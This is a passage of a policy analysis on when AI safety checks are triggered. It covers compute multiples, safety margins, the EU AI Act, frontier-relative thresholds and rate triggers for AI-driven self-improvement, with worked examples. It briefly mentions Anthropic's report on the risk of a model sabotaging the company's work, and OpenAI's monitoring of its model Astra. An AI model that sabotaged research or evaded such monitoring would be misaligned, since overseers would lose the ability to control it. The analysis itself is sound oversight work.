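Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defines a K-fold rise in effective compute as an improvement in a pre-trained model's performance on relevant tasks equal to that from training the baseline model with K times the compute. Doubling both the number of operations and the efficiency of the training methods therefore gives a fourfold rise. Effective compute thus accounts for the efficiency gains that weaken thresholds set in plain FLOP. But the result depends on which tasks the developer measures and which curve it fits, and a regulator can't check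 it against a data centre's records. Anthropic called the measurement an open research question.

Under that policy, either a fourfold rise or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements led to a comprehensive assessment. Anthropic counted the improvements in calendar time because it had no better way to measure them. It aimed to finish each assessment within about a month.

The interval for improvements was originally three months. Anthropic (2026) reports that in the policy's first year it finished one round of tests three days late, and that some tests left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason before it answers. The company concluded that the short interval had led teams to favor frequent testing over thorough testing, and it doubled the interval to six months in October 2024.

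Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and dropped the fourfold rule. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months. The report covers all of Anthropic's public models and the internal ones that pose significantly greater risks than those it has already reported on. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

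A fixed multiple was hard to maintain. According to the changelog's earlier entries, Anthropic had found that specific testing methods became outdated as research moved on, and that frequent deadlines lowered the quality of the tests. A report on a regular schedule can also cover several models together, while a compute multiple requires the company to track each run against a baseline. The drawback is that Anthropic itself judges whether a model is "significantly more capable".

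OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses on three areas of capability and sets a High and a Critical threshold in each. OpenAI was still using these thresholds in August 2026. They determine how the company responds to a test result, not how often it tests.

### How far apart the checks fall

If a developer checks its model each time compute rises by a factor of m, the number of checks during a rise by a factor of R is

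n = ln R / ln m, rounded down

A rise from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP is tenfold. Over that rise, a twofold rule requires three checks (the formula gives 3.3), while a fourfold rule (1.7) and a sixfold rule (1.3) require one each.

The table applies this to a hypothetical run that uses 10²⁴ FLOP a day for 100 days. The developer tests the model at 10²⁵ FLOP on day 10 and again at the end. Training methods don't change, so effective compute rises in proportion to FLOP.

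| Rise that requires a check | Checks on the way (10²⁵ FLOP) | Day of each check | Longest wait between tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 2, 4 and 8 | 20, 40 and 80 | 40 days |
| Fourfold | 4 | 40 | 60 days |
| Sixfold | 6 | 60 | 50 days |

The sixfold rule's longest wait is shorter than the fourfold rule's only because of when this run ends. In a run three times as long, the longest wait would be 240 days under the sixfold rule and 140 days under the fourfold rule.

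When checks are set at fixed multiples of compute, the waits between them get longer as the run goes on. With doublings, each wait is twice as long as the one before. The second draft of the EU's code recommended the reverse. A rule could keep the waits from growing by switching to equal amounts of compute, such as a check at every additional 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP once the run has passed 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In the example, the later checks would then fall on days 60 and 80.

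Testing also takes time. If the fourfold check starts on day 40 and takes a month, the results arrive on day 70. By then the developer has used 75% more compute than went into the tested snapshot, so a bad result would apply to a weaker model than the current one. Under the twofold rule, a month of tests begun on day 20 would still be running when the next check fell due on day 40. Pausing the run for every test would avoid both problems but leave thousands of expensive chips idle. The final Code uses a sensible compromise, with quick automated tests run often and slower ones only when the quick tests' results justify them.

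The multiples also matter across a series of models. Anthropic's example of a year of normal progress is a threefold increase in compute and a threefold gain in efficiency, which together make effective compute nine times as large. At that pace, a twofold rise takes about 3.8 months, a fourfold rise 7.6 months and a sixfold rise 9.8 months.

A calendar rule allows more progress between checks if the field speeds up. With six months between reports, effective compute rises threefold from one report to the next at the normal pace, but would rise ninefold if the field made two years' progress in one. A rule requiring a check at every fourfold increase would adjust by itself, requiring one every 3.8 months at the faster pace. Anthropic's extra analyses of individual models partly make up for the calendar rule's weakness, but they depend on the company recognising that a model is significantly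 more capable.

### Safety margins

A model that passes a test has to stay safe until the next one. Developers therefore need a safety margin, which means acting when a model is still some distance below the dangerous level. In effective compute, the condition is

E × m × g < T

where E is the model's present level, m is the rise allowed before the next check, g is the gain from everything else that may happen in the meantime, and T is the level at which the dangerous ability would appear.

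Suppose T is 2 × 10²⁶ and the model is at 4 × 10²⁵. Under a fourfold rule, the next check comes at 1.6 × 10²⁶, still below T. But if better post-training has the same effect as a further 1.5-fold increase, the model could reach the equivalent of 2.4 × 10²⁶, which is above T, and acquire the ability between checks. A rule requiring a sixfold margin would have made the developer act at the earlier check, because the model was only five times below T.

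Anthropic's original policy used a sixfold margin with fourfold spacing, which left a factor of 1.5 for every other kind of improvement. That is much smaller than the five- to twentyfold gain from post-training that Heim and Koessler cite. Covering gains of that size as well as fourfold spacing would require a margin of 20 to 80. This comparison is fair if testers evaluated a bare pre-trained model, but too harsh if they had already fine-tuned the snapshot and given it tools, because only later improvements would then count towards g.

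For the same reason, a rule based only on training compute can miss large changes. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning training behind OpenAI's o1 used far too little compute to trigger even a rule set at a twofold increase. Better prompting or a new software tool may require no training at all. Anthropic's six-month clause and the Code's triggers for tools and inference compute were both ways to catch such improvements.

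Someone other than the developer can also improve a model. Anthropic's 2025 policy required testers to use versions of the model without safety training, and to consider what capabilities a realistic attacker could add through fine-tuning, software or expert prompting. It included some margin for a thief who might spend months improving a stolen copy. The company acknowledged that it could hardly estimate how large this margin should be.

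The underlying difficulty is that nobody knows T. Anthropic disclosed that it hadn't designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin, and had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It removed the figure in October 2024 because the science of evaluation couldn't support a precise one. Anthropic thought the risk was minimal as long as abilities improved smoothly with scale, but accepted that it might need quantitative predictions later.

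The EU's code doesn't set a figure either. A signatory must choose a margin that suits the risk, considering later improvements to the model, the chance that testers failed to bring out its full abilities, and the chance that someone gets around the safeguards. It must also consider how accurate similar assessments have been, so a developer whose tests have repeatedly understated its models' abilities should use a wider margin.

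### What a failed check requires

Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, a signatory may go on developing, selling or using a model only if it has found the systemic risks acceptable. If they are unacceptable, or it can reasonably foresee that they soon will be, it must add safeguards and reassess the model before proceeding, and keep the model off the market or withdraw it if necessary. Read literally, this can stop a training run. But the signatory writes the criteria, chooses the safety margin and decides whether the model has passed, so a run is most likely to stop when the developer agrees that it should.

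Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the company had to show that a model was sufficiently far below a dangerous level. If it couldn't, it had to treat the model as having reached that level, even without evidence that it had, and strengthen its safeguards. If a model passed narrowly, the officer responsible for the policy could allow less than the usual fourfold rise before the next check.

If a model required stronger security that wasn't yet in place, the policy also barred Anthropic from training another model of equal or greater capability. Anthropic would compare the new model with the old one during pre-training and pause the run if the new one became as capable. As a last resort, it would delete the parameters of a model it couldn't secure.

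The 2026 policy commits Anthropic to delay development in far fewer cases. One is when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. Another is when all its competitors at that level can show that they have contained catastrophic risk and Anthropic has not yet matched their safeguards. In other cases, it promises to seriously consider pausing but is not obliged to pause.

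Anthropic's reason is that a careful developer that stops alone may leave AI development to careless ones, and would lose influence over safety research and policy. This is a serious objection to voluntary pauses, but a much weaker one to a law that imposes the same checks on every leading developer, since a company that failed a check would know that its rivals faced the same test. Anthropic thinks its industry-wide recommendations would work best if third parties decided which developers must make a safety case and whether each case was adequate. A law would still not cover developers in countries that don't adopt it.

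### Checks that changed a developer's plans

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, describes the clearest recent case. Over a few days, internal tests of Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released, showed large advances in coding and cybersecurity. OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Astra having reached the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. A model reaches that threshold if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and write working attacks on them without human help.

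OpenAI tightened its security controls, paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet them, and extended monitoring to all of the model's work as an agent, including during training and evaluation. A check before release therefore changed how a developer handled a model. OpenAI did not specify which activities it paused or whether they included training, so this is weaker evidence that a check can stop a training run.

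The timing also shows why margins matter. OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than High for cyber capabilities, but with Astra it could no longer rule out the next level, Critical. It was still putting the stricter controls in place when it announced the result, so Astra may have had the dangerous abilities before those controls were ready. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 framework, had already pointed out that OpenAI had not worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities.

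In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out required increasingly subjective judgements. It responded by publishing a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. In its July policy, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses for safety while less careful ones go ahead, had not yet arisen.

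Public evidence may understate the effect of these checks, because a developer can adjust a run after a worrying test without announcing it. It may also overstate the effect, because a developer can say it delayed out of caution when its reasons were commercial. A regulator could judge the effect more easily if developers had to record the date of each check, the result, and what they decided to do with the run.

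## Thresholds that move with the most advanced models

A frontier-relative trigger compares a model with other developers' models, rather than with its own earlier versions as a stage trigger does. An unchanged model can therefore fall outside the law as other models improve. The main example in force is the EU's requirement that high-impact capabilities "match or exceed" those recorded in the most advanced models. The European Commission does not treat this standard as fixed.

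The definition refers to "models" in the plural, so a model presumably doesn't have to equal the single best one. But the Act doesn't specify the size of the leading group, or how to compare a model that leads in biology with one that leads in programming. The word "recorded" suggests that only known results count, in which case a model that a developer keeps secret would not raise the standard for anyone else.

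In most cases, the presumption at 10²⁵ FLOP makes these questions unnecessary. They matter when the provider of a model above that figure contests the presumption, or when the Commission suspects that a model below it is as capable as the most advanced models.

### Measuring distance from the best models

The Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, asked outside experts how to apply the definition. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, recommend giving each model a single score based on a set of public benchmarks and comparing that score with a reference model's. The study doesn't bind the Commission.

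The proposed basket has six tests: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), GPQA Diamond (hard science questions), the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, HumanEval (short programs), and small subsets of two tests of AI agents, one in software engineering and one in machine learning. Their worked example uses the first four tests and 33 models. The method is the one Ruan and colleagues used to find a few underlying abilities behind many benchmark results. The regulator puts all the scores on a common scale and finds the weighted combination that accounts for the most variation between models. In the example, that combination explained 69% of the variation, and the formula was

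Score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA Diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

with each result entered as a fraction between 0 and 1.

Hobbhahn and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference model, purely for illustration. It scored 0.99, and nine of the 33 models scored at least that much. Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, scored 0.94 and would have reached the threshold with another 1.6 percentage points on GPQA Diamond.

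The choice of reference model matters far more than such small differences. The study suggests that by July 2025 a more realistic reference would have been OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The closest model in the example is o1-preview, an early version of o1. With that as the reference, only two of the 33 models would qualify. Hobbhahn and colleagues use statistics to rank the models, but leave the enforcement authority to decide how far down the ranking the duties should reach, based on legal, policy and risk considerations.

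To save money, they would test models in steps. A model that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests. The second step would set minimum scores on GPQA Diamond and MATH, and only models that met them would take the expensive agent tests. These minimum scores are also illustrative.

Every six months, the regulator would replace saturated benchmarks and raise the threshold. Models that fell below the new threshold would drop out of the category. A benchmark is saturated when the three best models are within one percentage point of the highest possible score. According to the study, HumanEval might already have reached that point by May 2025, five months before publication.

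A developer that wants to avoid the duties has a reason to score badly. The study proposes several safeguards:

- The regulator would specify exactly how to run each test, including which tools an agent gets.
- Developers could not train on the test questions, whether to raise the score or to lower it. Statistical checks and whistleblowers could expose those that did.
- The regulator could keep some test questions hidden.
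- If the regulator got a substantially better result with the methods the developer said it had used, the regulator's result would count.

Hobbhahn and colleagues also expect reputation to help, since customers see a low score as a sign of a poor model. That deterrent is weak when the developer gives the low score only to the regulator and advertises a higher one obtained with better tools. The last safeguard in the list is stronger, but the regulator needs access to the model and the skill to test it well.

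Poor testing can cause the same error without dishonesty. In the worked example, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 came third from last, far below the weaker DeepSeek-V3, because it kept running out of tokens before answering. The study describes this as a known fault in a proof of concept. In a real assessment, the same fault could have exempted one of the most capable models in the sample.

The method also requires a finished model, or at least a snapshot. Before a run starts, the regulator has to measure distance from the frontier another way, most obviously by planned compute as a share of the largest run to date.

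### How many models each rule covers

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models will exceed various compute thresholds. Their 90% intervals for the end of 2028 are 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, with a median of 165, and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶, with a median of 81. A rule covering models within a factor of ten of the largest training run would apply to a median of 14 to 16 new models a year.

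The first two of those figures are running totals and the last is a yearly count, so they aren't directly comparable. The table converts the totals into approximate yearly additions by subtracting each year's median from the next.

| New models covered each year (from medians) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP | 22 | 32 | 40 | 48 |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP | 7 | 17 | 23 | 34 |
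| Within a factor of ten of the largest run | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 |

By 2028 the EU's fixed threshold would cover about three times as many new models as the relative rule. That is a large difference for a regulator planning its staff, though much smaller than comparing 165 with 15 would suggest.

For the forecast, Kumar and Manning assumed that the total computing power used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of 3.4, from a detailed forecast of chip supply and spending, and 6.3, the historical growth in training compute. They assigned 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the following two years. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the same pattern as in 2017–2023, with the largest run taking between 5% and 50% of it.

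The steady count for the relative rule follows almost directly from these assumptions. In the historical pattern, the compute that developers spend on all models up to a given size is roughly proportional to that size. The number of models within a factor of ten of the largest is then about

n = ln 10 / s

where s is the largest run's share of all training compute that year. The middle of Kumar and Manning's range for s is about 16%, which gives 2.303 / 0.158, or 14.6 models. Total compute doesn't appear in the formula, so the count stays level however fast compute grows.

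The number of models would change with the market. If many companies were training at the largest scale, so that the largest run took only 5% of the total, the formula would give 46 models. If the largest run took 50%, it would give about five. The historical counts also varied, from 7 models in 2020 to 19 in 2021 and 11 in 2023. A relative rule should therefore give a regulator a stable workload on average, but not in every year.

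Kumar and Manning checked their method against historical counts from 2020 to 2023, and every count fell within its 90% interval. They had fitted the method to data that included those years, so this is weaker support than a test on new data would be. Their database also leaves out many less prominent models, so the medians for fixed thresholds are probably too low. On the other hand, some of the models will never be sold in the EU.

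They also describe how a relative rule could work in practice. At the start of each three-month period, the regulator would identify the largest existing model, and the duties would apply to any model trained in that period that was at least a tenth as large. Developers could then plan around a known figure. But a long training run could span several periods, and if the largest run grows 4.5-fold a year, the threshold roughly doubles in six months. A law would therefore have to specify whether the threshold at the start or the end of the run applies.

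### The model that drops out

The main objection to relative rules is that a model's danger doesn't depend on how good its competitors are. Suppose the largest run uses 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the law covers models within a factor of ten of it, so the threshold is 5 × 10²⁵. A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP is covered. When the largest run reaches 5 × 10²⁷, the threshold rises to 5 × 10²⁶ and the law no longer covers the 10²⁶ model, even though it can still do everything it could do before.

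New models make the problem worse. At 4.5-fold growth a year, the largest run grows tenfold in about eighteen months. If training methods also become three times as efficient each year, a new model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would perform like an old one trained with about 5.4 × 10²⁶. The law would therefore exempt a new model slightly more capable than the world's best model eighteen months earlier. A fixed threshold also weakens as methods improve, but a relative threshold weakens faster because it rises with the largest run.

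Defenders of relative rules can reply that circumstances have changed since models of that class first appeared. Regulators have had a year and a half to study them, companies have fixed the software flaws they can find, and a criminal who can use a much stronger model has little reason to want this one.

The argument about defences is most convincing for cyberattacks, where a strong new model can help defenders find and fix the flaws that weaker models would exploit, although many organisations install fixes late or never. It is much less convincing for biological weapons, because better vaccines and screening of DNA orders can take years, and their timing doesn't depend on the largest training run.

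The total risk also depends on the number of models. In Kumar and Manning's median projections, the total number of released models above 10²⁶ FLOP rises from 7 at the end of 2025 to 81 at the end of 2028. If each had the same chance of contributing to a disaster, defences would have to cut that chance by more than 90% to keep the total risk from rising. The required cut would be smaller in practice because developers retire old models, but it would still be large.

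The argument that criminals will prefer the stronger model is also flawed. The stronger model's developer must test it, secure it and add safeguards, so a somewhat weaker model with none of these protections may be more useful for doing harm.

The reply is sometimes right, but a purely relative rule releases a model from regulation even when the reply is wrong, because the release depends only on the size of another developer's run. One unusually large run could release every competitor's models at once, even if no regulator had tested them yet.

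The EU's combination of rules avoids the worst of this problem. A model above 10²⁵ FLOP doesn't leave the category automatically when it falls behind the frontier, because its provider still has to contest the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model based on its impact. A legislature that preferred a relative threshold could get a similar result by keeping any model with a listed dangerous ability covered, however far behind it fell.

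### Regulating what nobody understands yet

Another answer to the objection is to base the duty on how well a model is understood. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* calls this an epistemic element. The law would distinguish well-understood models from poorly understood ones that may pose unfamiliar risks, and models would leave the second category once regulators knew enough about them.

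As the Institute for Law and AI describes it, the Toxic Substances Control Act, the United States law on industrial chemicals, prohibits anyone from making a "new chemical substance" without a license. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that companies make or have made in the country, and any substance not on the list counts as new. Officials can therefore decide whether the rule applies without judging how dangerous a substance is.

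Applied to AI, this approach would keep the 10²⁶ model in the category until the regulator had tested enough models like it, whether or not the largest run kept growing. Leaving the category would not make it lawful to sell a model with known dangers. A regulator could handle those dangers under separate, more precise rules, just as it can restrict a familiar poison.

The analogy fails because models are harder to identify than molecules. A molecule is the same substance whoever makes it, so a list of names is enough. Two models trained with the same compute can have different abilities, and a developer can alter either of them with an update. The law would therefore need a test for when a new model is similar enough to a known one. *Legal Considerations* concludes that legislators would probably have to use a proxy for unknown capabilities, or let a regulator classify models by a set procedure.

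The 10²⁶ threshold in Executive Order 14110 was partly a proxy of this kind. When President Biden signed the order, the most capable models had used no more than 5 × 10²⁵ operations, so no one had experience with a model trained above the threshold. According to Kumar and Manning, two public models had passed it by April 2025. A fixed threshold can match the limit of what people understand for only a short time.

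Officials who fear blame could also be slow to declare a model class understood. A deadline would help. For example, a class could leave the list after a year of testing unless the regulator published a reason to keep it there. But a deadline brings back some of the original problem, because the regulator may not have had the staff to do the tests.

### Who moves the line in the EU

A fixed threshold can also track the most advanced models if regulators keep revising it. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, the Commission must amend the compute threshold through delegated acts, a form of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. The Commission can raise or lower the figure and add benchmarks and other indicators, but it has no deadline for doing so.

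Calls to raise the threshold began before the duties applied. In mid-2025 an industry submission, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, asked for a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, if possible before that August. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. The Commission promised to brief governments that September.

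In February 2026 the European Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later it still had not committed to a change, although tens of models were likely to pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). Enforcement began in August. In November the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* described the new expert panel's first areas of work, which include evaluations, cyber risk and loss of control but not a revision of the threshold.

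Some of the delay may reflect a real difficulty. In 2025, the law firm Pinsent Masons commented that many models were probably above the threshold, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that developers could reach frontier capabilities with less compute. A higher threshold would reduce the number of models above it, but would make it harder to cover frontier models trained with less compute.

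The relief would also be temporary. On Kumar and Manning's median forecasts, raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP would cut the number of models above it at the end of 2026 from 77 to 24. By the end of 2028, 81 models would exceed the new threshold, and the Commission would have to debate raising it again.

The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Technical State of Play* proposes adding a second, higher threshold above the current one. Models above it would be presumed to pose "severe systemic risk" and would face stricter requirements. This would let the Commission concentrate on the largest models without exempting the others. France and Germany wanted fewer companies to have duties, which a second threshold wouldn't achieve.

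### Who moves the line in the United States

The FRONTIER Act's power to raise its threshold, but not lower it, would help a regulator with too many models to supervise. It would not help if better methods let developers reach dangerous abilities with less than 10²⁶ operations, because only Congress could bring those models under the Act. The last version of California's SB 1047 would have let a state agency raise or lower the compute threshold from 2027, with the original figure staying in force until the agency acted. But the agency could not have changed the $100 million cost condition, which the statute fixed.

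Even a federal agency with full powers usually moves slowly. It must publish a proposal, take comments, answer them and publish the final rule, then normally wait another 30 to 60 days before the rule takes effect. *Legal Considerations* puts the time from proposal to final rule at several months to several years. For rules with large economic effects, review by a White House office typically adds several months. If the largest training run grows 4.5-fold a year, it becomes about twenty times larger during a two-year rulemaking, so the new threshold would already be out of date when it took effect.

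Agencies can issue rules faster when they have good cause. In October 2023 the Commerce Department skipped the usual 30-day wait for a rule on selling AI chips to China. Congress could shorten the procedure for threshold updates or set a deadline for each one. It could also put a formula in the statute, such as a tenth of the largest known run, and have the agency publish the result every quarter. The published figure would then lag by a factor of about 1.5 at most, if the agency knew the size of the largest run.

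Courts may also limit what an agency can do. Until 2024, federal judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges now accept an agency's reading only if it persuades them. *Legal Considerations* gives the example of a dispute over the phrase "small electric motor". In 2010 the Department of Energy decided that the phrase covered motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers argued that a motor above 1 horsepower was not small. The department won in 2011 because the court deferred to it, and a similar rule would be easier to challenge today.

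A phrase like "the most advanced models" invites the same kind of lawsuit, with much more money at stake. Congress can reduce the risk by expressly authorising an agency to define the term and update the definition. A narrow authorisation that covers only the number would prevent the agency from switching to a better measure. A very broad one could exceed constitutional limits on how much lawmaking Congress may delegate, which some commentators expect the Supreme Court to tighten. The safest statute would probably name the agency, list the factors it must consider and let it change both the number and the measure.

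American export controls on supercomputers show why the choice of measure matters. In the 1990s and early 2000s, the rules defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary commercial computers soon passed the original threshold, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly to avoid harming American manufacturers. The measure itself eventually became obsolete, and the institute judged that for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

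A relative rule would have solved the first of those problems, since a threshold set at a tenth of the fastest machine's speed needs no revision, but it would not have helped with the second. Training compute could fail as a measure in the same way if reasoning training and distillation keep weakening its connection with ability. A threshold at a tenth of the largest run's compute would then be up to date but still cover the wrong models.

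## Triggers based on the speed of progress

A rate trigger compares a company, or the whole field, with its own past, unlike a frontier-relative rule. To set a rate trigger, lawmakers need to decide what rate of progress is too fast, but they don't need to predict how capable AI will eventually become.

The main concern behind these triggers is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held an expert workshop on the subject in July 2025. The resulting report, *When AI Builds AI*, describes automated AI research as a potential source of "major strategic surprise". The experts disagreed about how likely that was, and some saw AI research tools as an ordinary extension of existing software.

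### The companies' thresholds

The most explicit rate triggers are in AI companies' own safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three areas, one of which is AI self-improvement. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critical essay, quotes the framework's Critical threshold for that area. A model reaches the threshold either by being a superhuman research scientist or by producing a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is a generation every four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks per generation in 2024.

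If a model reached the threshold, OpenAI would have to halt further development until it had specified suitable safeguards and security controls. It may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI has said it would do so only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and that it would still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

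Anthropic sets a lower speed. Its February 2026 policy referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. This could mean either twice as much progress or twice as much work per researcher, so in April Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in the combined capabilities of AI. For the July version's threshold to be met, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at both twice the normal rate and twice the fastest rate it sustained over at least three model generations before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that automated research is a substantial cause and that the trend will lead to even greater acceleration. A model also crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

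Doubling the rate means doing two years' work in one, so the yearly gains multiply. If effective compute normally rises by a factor of nine in a year, then at r times the normal rate it rises by

S = 9ʳ

A doubled rate gives 81, which is Anthropic's example. OpenAI's fivefold rate, if it lasted a year, would give about 59,000. The two companies are therefore watching for very different events, and OpenAI would act much later.

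OpenAI's trigger also leads to a much stronger duty than Anthropic's. As GovAI explains, Anthropic commits at its own threshold to pursue the relevant goals in its public safety roadmap, including ambitious security research, AI-assisted review of logs from all critical development work, and systematic alignment tests of its models. It must also publish the findings and have at least one outside expert review them. Anthropic must delay development only in the few cases that depend on its competitors.

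Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework has a similar threshold for models that make AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. If a model reaches it, the company plans to tighten security for the model's parameters and have the safety case reviewed before release. For the most advanced research abilities, the review also covers large-scale internal use. The word "substantially" gives the company more discretion than a specific multiple of that rate would, though a multiple also requires judgement about the baseline.

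### Measuring speed

The best-known measure is the time horizon developed by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. METR gives a model software tasks and records how long skilled people take to do the same ones. It fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the length of the task, then finds the length at which the model succeeds half the time. A 12-hour horizon means that the model has an even chance on tasks that take a person 12 hours, however long the model itself takes. Plotting horizons against release dates gives a trend, which can be written as

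H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

where H₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the number of months since then and d is the doubling time in months. A shorter doubling time means faster progress.

Capability indexes cover a wider range of abilities. Epoch AI's index combines results from many benchmarks by estimating each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability. This puts models on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks. Anthropic maintains its own version of the index. Progress is steady if scores rise along a straight line over time, and it would indicate acceleration if the line became steeper.

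Companies can also measure how much research work AI does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that a typical engineer at the company was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and that Claude wrote more than 80% of that code in May. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of AI agents' work for each day of human work by mid-August.

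These figures are available quickly, and an auditor could check them against logs, but they overstate the effect on progress. Anthropic itself warns that lines of code measure quantity over quality. Even if engineers wrote code eight times as fast, a project in which coding took half the time would finish only 1.8 times as fast, because the other half would take as long as before. Experiments also have to wait for chips, however quickly engineers write the code.

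### What the 2026 measurements found

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the doubling time for time horizons has fallen from seven months to about four. It describes Claude models advancing from tasks that take a person about four minutes to tasks that take about 12 hours. That is a 180-fold increase, or seven and a half doublings.

*System Card: Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) sets out Anthropic's method for testing the pace of progress with a capability index. The model published with the card in April scored above the index's long-term trend, and in June its successor, Claude Mythos 5, was above the trend by a similar amount. Anthropic interpreted this as one jump followed by progress at the usual rate. It added that unpublished internal measures showed no sustained doubling of that rate caused by AI. Its automated research tests were consistent with this, but they could rule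 out a dramatic acceleration only for models that scored below certain thresholds, and recent models had passed those thresholds.

In July, Anthropic also judged that Claude Opus 5 had not crossed the company's threshold for acceleration due to AI. By August it was less confident. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said that AI was making its research significantly faster, though it did not believe the pace had doubled. In September, Anthropic again found no sustained doubling with Claude Mythos 5.1, and said its observations were consistent with the "early signs of potential acceleration" it had reported in August.

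In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its external review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. In the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR asked for more early-warning indicators because acceleration could come before AI can completely replace researchers. Its later tests of Mythos 5 were consistent with Anthropic's conclusion that the model had not crossed the threshold.

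The 2026 evidence therefore supports the claim that progress has accelerated somewhat, but not that AI has doubled its speed. Task horizons are doubling in less time, but the cause is unclear because more compute, better reasoning training or a larger research staff could each contribute.

### The noise problem

A change in speed is harder to detect than a change in level, because it requires at least two measurements and both contain errors. Suppose a model has a 12-hour horizon today. If horizons double every seven months, the best model in six months should have a horizon of about 22 hours. If they double every four months, it should be about 34 hours. The growth factors are

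2^(6/7) ≈ 1.8 and 2^(6/4) ≈ 2.8

If each measurement is uncertain by a factor of two, the slower trend could produce a reading anywhere from 11 to 43 hours, and the faster one from 17 to 68. A reading of 28 hours falls well within both ranges. This calculation understates the uncertainty because it treats the 12-hour starting figure as exact.

If each reading has a 95% margin of error of a factor of two, and the errors are independent, the margin of error for the growth between them is a factor of 2^√2, or about 2.7. The two trends have to differ by more than a factor of 2.7 before a pair of readings can reliably separate them.

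| Months between readings | Growth if horizons double every seven months | Growth if they double every four months | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| 12 | 3.3 | 8.0 | 2.4 |
| 14 | 4.0 | 11.3 | 2.8 |

The ratio passes 2.7 after about 13 months. Even with a new reading every month, it would take about ten months to tell the trends apart, and probably longer in practice, because METR would be testing successive models on many of the same tasks, so the errors in the readings would not be independent.

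A capability index can be less noisy. Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98 on Anthropic's index, with a 95% interval from 158.20 to 169.00. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, equates 1.5 points with about a month of progress, so the interval covers about seven months. If other models' scores were about as uncertain, and their errors were independent, two scores taken about five months apart could distinguish a doubled pace from the normal one.

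Two scores are not enough to distinguish a lasting change of pace from a single jump. Mowshowitz describes the Mythos models as several months ahead of the trend, so a line drawn from an earlier model to Mythos Preview would have shown a sharp acceleration. Anthropic's interpretation of Mythos 5 as a return to the normal pace after a jump is plausible, but one score can be uncertain by months of progress, so two models above the line are weak evidence against a steeper trend. A rule should therefore require several models above the old trend, even though it would then trigger later.

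### Saturated tests and moving baselines

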